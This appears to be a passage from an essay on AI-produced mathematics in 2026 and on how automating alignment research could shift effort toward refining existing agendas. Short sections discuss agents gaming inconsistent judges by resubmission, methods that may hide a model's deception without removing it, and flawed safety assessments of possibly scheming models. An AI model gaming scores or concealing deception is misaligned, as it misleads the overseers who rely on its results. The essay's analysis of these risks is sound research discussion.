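Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372. One might expect a higher share from AI, because many conjectures say that every object of some kind has a certain property, so a single object without the property refutes them, and a computer can try a great many objects. Two of the AI results that drew attention in late July were disproofs, of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture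 and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported.

### An exotic sphere in four dimensions

Even finding a counterexample can take far more than trying candidates. On December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture descends from Henri Poincaré's 1904 question of whether a three-dimensional space that resembles a sphere in certain basic ways must be one. Mathematicians later asked the same about other dimensions. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) credits the answers to Stephen Smale for five dimensions and above in 1961, Michael Freedman for four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman for three in 2002–2003.

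In Freedman's answer, two spaces count as the same if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. The smooth version also requires both directions to be smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the rule y = x³, which matches each point on one line with exactly one point on another. The rule is smooth, but its reverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero, so the matching is continuous in both directions but smooth in only one. The two lines are still smoothly the same, because the rule y = x is smooth in both directions. So proving that a space is not smoothly a sphere requires ruling out every possible matching.

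Mathematicians show that two spaces are different by using an invariant, something they can calculate for each space that must agree if the spaces are the same. A simple invariant is the number of holes. The surface of a ball has none and the surface of a doughnut has one, so the two can't be matched. Counting holes doesn't help with this problem, because any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously has the same number of holes.

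The model's main paper uses a subtler invariant called a skein lasagna module, which the mathematicians Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Place a surface inside the four-dimensional space and cut out some small balls. The surface meets the boundary of each ball in closed loops, which may be knotted or linked.
2. Label each ball with an element of Khovanov homology, an algebraic tool for telling knots and links apart. The labeled surface is a "lasagna filling".
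3. Treat certain fillings as equal, according to fixed rules, and allow fillings to be added together and multiplied by numbers. The result is the module.

For the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, the module has only one dimension, so any two fillings are multiples of a single element. The model constructed new spaces that match the sphere continuously. The surfaces it considered in these spaces are made of pairs of parallel doughnut shapes with opposite orientations, as 杨 (2026) describes in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. It proved that these surfaces are linearly independent in the module, meaning that none is a combination of the others. That could not happen in the ordinary sphere, so the new spaces cannot be matched to it smoothly, which makes them "exotic" spheres.

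The model found a second proof that works by counting monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. This one is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was "very excited" because the first proof "follows a program that I had a hand in developing". The idea that made this proof possible therefore came from people, but the model still had to find the right spaces and surfaces and prove that the invariant distinguishes them, which nobody had managed to do.

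The result gives other researchers something to build on, mainly a set of new objects to study. If the conjecture had been true, the subject would largely have closed. Now mathematicians can ask how many smooth versions of the four-dimensional sphere there are and which invariants distinguish them. The model had already begun this work in five companion papers, on topics such as what happens when two exotic spheres are joined. The disproof opened new work in that sense, but these were the obvious next questions. After John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, mathematicians went on to count 28 smooth versions of the seven-dimensional sphere, with mirror images counted separately.

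### Old techniques in unexpected places

Some of the October proofs also used human techniques in surprising ways. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions within days of the release. Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave over the long run. Sauer and Sabine Braun had used the trick in a paper on curvature, and OpenAI's model used both the trick and the paper in "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly have been further apart. Tim Santens wrote that another result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed like "complete science fiction".

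These are gut reactions from people who chose to write in. But Sauer was well placed to judge the use of that technique, and he also pointed out that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. In TasteVal's terms, a known technique applied to a new problem might count only as composed or modified, so a low novelty rating is weak evidence of how difficult or valuable the work is. Mathematics was also the field where machine ideas came closest to human papers in Tang and Yang's study.

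A proof can also contain ideas that are more useful than its conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understood the ideas in the 372 papers, they could do "all sorts of new things" with them (*The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson, 2026). Some of these solutions may therefore open new research agendas later. Extracting the ideas from the proofs could take a long time, however, because hundreds of papers arrived on one day.

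### Who posed the problems

By August 2026, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of questions, some ambiguous. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each, so he helped pose them. Quanta reports that Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

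Stating a problem well can be the larger part of a mathematical achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he ranks as his second best. It is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are easier still. The difficulty presumably lay in seeing which definitions to use. An AI system given those definitions and the theorem's statement might prove it in minutes without having done the hardest part. Theorems could even multiply while understanding lags behind. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway, though he offers it as a future to avoid, not as a prediction.

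Computers have occasionally generated conjectures that mathematicians took up. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that generated inequalities between known properties of graphs. One was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never larger than the number of points in the largest set with no direct links between them. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. In 2021, a neural network at DeepMind found a pattern linking two kinds of knot measurements, and mathematicians turned the pattern into a theorem. In both cases, the computer found a relationship between quantities that people had already defined.

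There is no clear case of mathematicians taking up a conjecture, definition or research program from the language models behind the 2026 results. This is weak evidence that the models can't produce one. The tasks people chose could explain it equally well, since OpenAI asked its model to solve 4,000 problems, not to pose any. A conjecture from 2026 has also had little time to attract other researchers.

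Posing a problem and solving it are different activities, for people as well as AI. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem but didn't pose it. AI's solutions to open problems therefore don't show whether it can pose its own, which matters for predicting what it will do without a list of problems. Raising this distinction may look like moving the goalposts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, objects to the "neverending shell game" in which skeptics dismiss whatever AI has just done and demand something else. His objection is fair if the skeptic concludes that AI has done nothing deep, but the distinction between posing and solving problems long predates these results.

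### Proof checkers and alignment

Few problems in alignment are as widely agreed on as those in mathematics, and few answers are as easy to check. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open mathematical problems to anyone with an AI agent and uses a proof checker to determine whether each answer counts. But only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, already had a formal statement in Lean. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to make sure the statement matches what mathematicians had in mind. The corresponding step in alignment is deciding, for example, what counts as deception and which tests capture it.

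A proof checker also reduces what an agent can gain by gaming the score. Arcadia Impact's agents kept resubmitting the same blog post because inconsistent judges might eventually rate it higher. With a proof checker, resubmitting a faulty proof or adding caveats to it achieves nothing. Mathematicians could still examine each step of the OpenAI October proofs that were not fully formalized. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. By contrast, a method that makes a model look less deceptive on every available test may have removed the deception or only hidden it.

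The mathematical results carry over best to the mathematical parts of alignment. A model like OpenAI's could probably find a proof like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave for regret-based training, and Lean could check it. But no proof can show that its assumptions, such as a correct reward signal, hold for a real system. Researchers also have to choose what to prove. A theorem about goal misgeneralization may not settle anything about mesa-optimizers, because the two are defined differently.

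## What automation would do to the balance of alignment research

At the leading AI companies, people still choose which research problems to work on, while AI agents do a growing share of the other work. The balance between refining alignment agendas and opening new ones will therefore depend partly on how people use the time they save.

### What AI companies delegate now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The agents' output had grown in every type of work since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text they produced. The amount of text is a poor measure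 of influence, though, because an agent can suggest a new direction in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to test it.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

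In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In June, Anthropic had written that it expected people to be occupied mainly with setting direction, which it put at a "single-digit fraction" of the work.

These numbers measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for only the tasks that researchers thought worth delegating. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, but Claude models supplied the ratings behind it, and an agent can lead a project without choosing the problem. The single-digit fraction comes from an argument about what would happen if Claude never acquired good research taste, and Anthropic didn't say how it arrived at the number. Setting direction includes routine choices about priorities,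 so opening new agendas must be a smaller fraction. None of the three figures measures how often an agent poses a problem that other researchers take up.

### Where the freed time goes

Wen and colleagues are optimistic about automation. They say alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them, so every hour spent on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment more. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can do that work. They also hope for an indirect benefit, because agents can now work on weak-to-strong supervision, and a general solution to it would help people train models on research that no automatic score can measure.

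This argument assumes that delegating a task saves most of the time it would have taken, but agents still need considerable supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

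The argument also assumes that people will use the saved time for riskier questions. Anthropic's staff have used Claude for work that would otherwise not have happened, but the examples Anthropic gives are exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of software error, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly worth making, but they did not raise a new research question.

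Automation could instead draw more money, computing power and attention to refining by making it cheap and its results easy to count. Anthropic spent $18,000 on the weak-to-strong run and got a large gain that is easy to report. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the same money would pay for 120 hours of work. A researcher could spend those three weeks asking whether the score measures the right thing and have no result to report. A manager who has to justify a budget will find spending on the agents easier to defend, as one would expect from March's argument about quick and clear feedback.

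Computing power moves quickly to wherever people can use it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Agents working to raise a score can nearly always use more computing, so any surplus would naturally go to them. This need not hurt researchers whose work is mostly thinking and writing, such as the work behind the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers. It is a bigger obstacle for those who need experiments to find out whether a new problem is real.

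The strength of this pull depends on how soon useful refinements run out. If agents quickly find most of the available improvements on known problems, new problems will become more valuable relative to further improvements. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Those tasks could include opening new agendas, but they could just as well be reviewing the agents' work and getting enough processors to run it.

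### Share and volume

Work that opens new research agendas could shrink as a share of all alignment research while growing in total amount, so both sides of this argument could be right, one about the share and the other about the amount.

Take an invented example in which 100 people do alignment research, 80 of them refining and 20 opening, and each produces one unit of output a year. Automation then makes refining ten times as productive and leaves opening unchanged. If nobody changes jobs, refining produces 800 units and opening still produces 20, so opening falls from 20% of output to about 2%. To find how many people must work on opening to keep it at 20%, call that number *x* and solve:

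x / (x + 10(100 − x)) = 0.2

The answer is about 71, so 51 people have to move. The volume of opening then more than triples.

| Invented example | People opening | Opening output | Refining output | Opening's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Nobody moves | 20 | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 10 people move to opening | 30 | 30 | 700 | 4.1% |
| 51 people move to opening | 71 | 71 | 290 | 19.7% |
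| 10 people move to refining | 10 | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |

If ten people move to opening new agendas, the volume of that work rises by half, as Wen and colleagues would hope, even though its share falls to about a fifth of what it was. So a falling share is not evidence that researchers have abandoned new questions. The last row is more worrying because opening loses volume as well as share when easier refining draws people in.

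The tenfold gain is only for illustration, although one Anthropic employee said models implement and test people's ideas about ten times faster than before. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their own output about fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. If refining became four times as productive and no researchers moved between refining and opening, opening's share would fall to 6%. Agents would presumably also help with opening, for example by searching the literature or running a quick first test. If they made opening twice as productive and refining ten times as productive, opening's share would be just under 5%.

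The example also treats all units of output as equal, though one good new problem can matter more than hundreds of small improvements. Fast agents may make a new problem matter even more, because they could run a thousand experiments in a week on an agenda that would once have waited years for enough researchers.

Anthropic argues that a small share would not hold progress back much. It points out that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be a fair description of making models more capable, but it is less convincing for alignment, where nobody can be sure that the right problems have already been identified.

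If only a small share of output opens new lines of research, that could also do harm because people have limited attention. In the example, one unit of output in five opens a new line before automation, and one in 41 does afterward if no researchers switch from refining to opening. If reviewers and funders can read only as much as they do now, they will come across far fewer new problems, even though researchers pose as many as before.

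### What happened when scientists adopted AI tools

Scientists in other fields have used simpler AI tools for decades, and their record offers some evidence about which way automation would shift the balance. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. James Evans, a coauthor, also worked on the study of how often scientists link new pairs of chemicals.

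Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

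To measure how much ground the papers covered, Hao and colleagues turned each one into an embedding. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that used AI were also more concentrated by an entropy measure, which takes all the papers into account and so should be less erratic than a measure based on the single farthest one.

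Another result bears more directly on opening new agendas. Papers that cited the same piece of AI research cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same piece of other research. Hao and colleagues regard such citations between later papers as typical of an emerging field, and they conclude that AI tools seem to automate established fields more than they help explore new ones. The best explanation they found is that AI use concentrates where data is plentiful. A topic's existing popularity and funding made almost no difference.

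If data attracts AI use in the natural sciences, benchmarks could do the same in alignment. But the comparison is limited because most of the papers used older machine learning methods, not research agents, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science. They also acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and questions with plenty of data may suit both AI and a narrower kind of paper.

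The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it also doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. Papers that used AI are less than 1% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the range of topics could have stayed the same or even grown. As in the invented example, the mix can change without any loss of volume.

AI can also lead researchers to neglected topics. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines the effects of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Early drug development did not shift in this way. Unlike most of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study, AlphaFold supplied information where there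 had been none. AI may therefore be more likely to narrow a field when it makes existing data more useful than when it fills gaps in the data.

### When distant ideas pay off

Economists have also tried to work out which way the balance should move in theory. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model companies that innovate by combining two existing ideas. A company chooses how far apart the ideas should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more knowledge when they do. The inventor then has a monopoly until a rival's discovery replaces it. In simplified form, a company picks the distance *d* that makes this expression as large as possible:

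p(d) × Q(d) / (r + H(d))

Here p is the rate at which attempts succeed, Q is the factor by which a success multiplies existing knowledge, r is the discount rate, and H is the rate at which rivals replace the inventor. H rises with distance because a more distant discovery gives rivals more to build on.

Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI helps most with distant combinations. With the numbers in their main simulation, automating half of all research tasks makes an attempt at distance 2 succeed about 2.7 times as often, but an attempt at distance 0.5 only about 1.3 times as often. Companies therefore try more distant combinations at first. But AI helps their rivals too, so monopolies get shorter, and companies go back to safer combinations once AI does more than about 80% of research tasks. In another simulation, where distant discoveries open up more follow-up work, this happens at about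 25%.

The turning points are too far apart for the model to predict when a real field would turn back. In the model, companies turn back because distant discoveries give rivals more opportunities than nearby ones. Without that difference, they would keep choosing greater distances as automation increased. The problem with opening an agenda, in this model, is that other people benefit from it. Alignment researchers rarely hold monopolies, but they compete for credit and funding. If one of them poses a new problem, a rival's agents may publish the obvious follow-up work within days.

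The assumption that AI favors distance is open to question. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that AI models tend to connect separate lines of work, but such ideas don't necessarily pose new problems. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the order is reversed, so that moderately capable AI encourages incremental research and only highly capable AI encourages novel work. Theory alone doesn't settle the question, because each model's answer depends on its assumptions about AI and competition.

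### Research that is hard to check

Both economic models take for granted that people can recognize a success. In alignment, this is often the difficult part, and it affects which kinds of research people can safely hand to agents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measure has improved, as in the work on ten alignment failures.
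- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether an explanation fits the data. Experiments or mathematics can help settle disagreements.
- In "conceptual research", they have little to go on except thinking and arguing, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting.

Carlsmith expects agents to manage the first two kinds sooner, because people have a good record of judging them and a much weaker record of judging conceptual work. His categories don't correspond to the distinction between refining and opening agendas. He classes the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers as conceptual and the 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization as empirical, but both opened agendas. Agents might therefore learn to open empirical agendas, where an experiment can quickly show that a problem is real, well before anyone can trust them to open conceptual ones.

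He proposes using automated empirical research to make conceptual research easier to check. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find the ones they had missed. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce those results. Agents could run huge numbers of such experiments and keep the methods that work.

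This plan would tilt alignment research further toward questions with checkable answers, at least for a while. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it would work. He thinks people may be able to build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances, though he expects that reaching safe superintelligence will later require them. The plan's main risk is that methods tested on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them. The plan also needs time, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that there won't be enough.

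Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about that step. They argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of a new model's safety without intending to deceive. The danger comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. This is close to deciding how much a field should refine existing agendas and how much it should open new ones.

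Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes on these tasks would be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents can also go wrong in ways no reviewer would think to check. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. And copies of the same model will tend to make the same errors, so a hundred results that agree may be little stronger evidence than one.

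They illustrate the last problem with ten papers, each of which finds evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten might rest on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the results are independent, the odds that it is safe are 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would be as likely as a safe one to produce all ten results. The chance of scheming is then about 9%.

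An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change that figure. But if a test of the theory cut the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. Running that test might be ordinary refining once someone doubted the theory, but raising the doubt is closer to opening an agenda. This is the strongest reason to care about the share of new framings as well as their volume. As agents produce more results within the old framings, people may grow more confident than the evidence justifies.

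Having agents supply the new framings would create a different risk. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people define a measure such as PGR and agents optimize it, the agents' mistakes affect only their own results. If agents also define the measure, a flaw in it will affect all the research that uses it.

This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Other sciences have also recovered from shared mistakes. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travels through an invisible "ether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But physicists had decades to correct their mistake, while a company that releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment might not get the chance.

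### Three ways to keep new questions coming

The easiest remedy is to give agents varied directions. This seemed to help in the weak-to-strong experiment but made no measurable difference on well-studied failures, and in both cases only the agents' methods varied. Giving agents different problems would do more to improve the balance, but someone has to find those problems first. Varied directions also wouldn't remove the errors that agents share because they run on the same model.

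Building benchmarks for neglected failures could have a larger effect. A benchmark might give researchers a place to start on a neglected failure, as AlphaFold did for little-studied proteins. It would also make the pursuit of scores useful, because a new score could draw agents and funding to a neglected problem.

A benchmark built on a poor understanding of a problem will have flaws, and agents will optimize for those flaws along with everything else. Chen and colleagues note that people also have to revise benchmarks for particular models as the tasks become too easy. They did not test whether their agents' fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a fix that scores well on a sound benchmark might still not last. Some problems can't be benchmarked yet, as was true of mesa-optimizers in 2019. If funders support only problems that have benchmarks, early work on the others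 will go unfunded.

The remaining proposal is to keep people in charge of research direction, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do now. This guards against all the agents adopting the same flawed framing at once, but only if people have the time and judgment to notice the flaw. Even experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are better. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people will eventually work like a funding body, evaluating research that agents have proposed and carried out. They would make the final decision but might see only the options that agents put forward. As models get better at suggesting the next step in a project, people will also be more tempted to accept their suggestions about where the project should go.

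A research leader who sets the direction could still spend every hour choosing among refinements and none on new problems. Organizations could protect time for new problems by reserving some salaries and computing power for work that isn't scored, and by tracking how many people do it. The share of total output that opens new agendas would be a poor target, because it falls whenever agents get faster at refining existing ones.

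Bazzichi and colleagues' model suggests that public or charitable funders should pay for this work. Under certain conditions, companies in the model choose combinations of ideas that are too close together, because they ignore the benefits that later discoveries bring to everyone else. A public or charitable funder has less reason to ignore those benefits. If a new alignment problem attracts a thousand agents from rival laboratories, the person who posed it may lose the chance to do the follow-up work, but the funder still gets the research it wanted.
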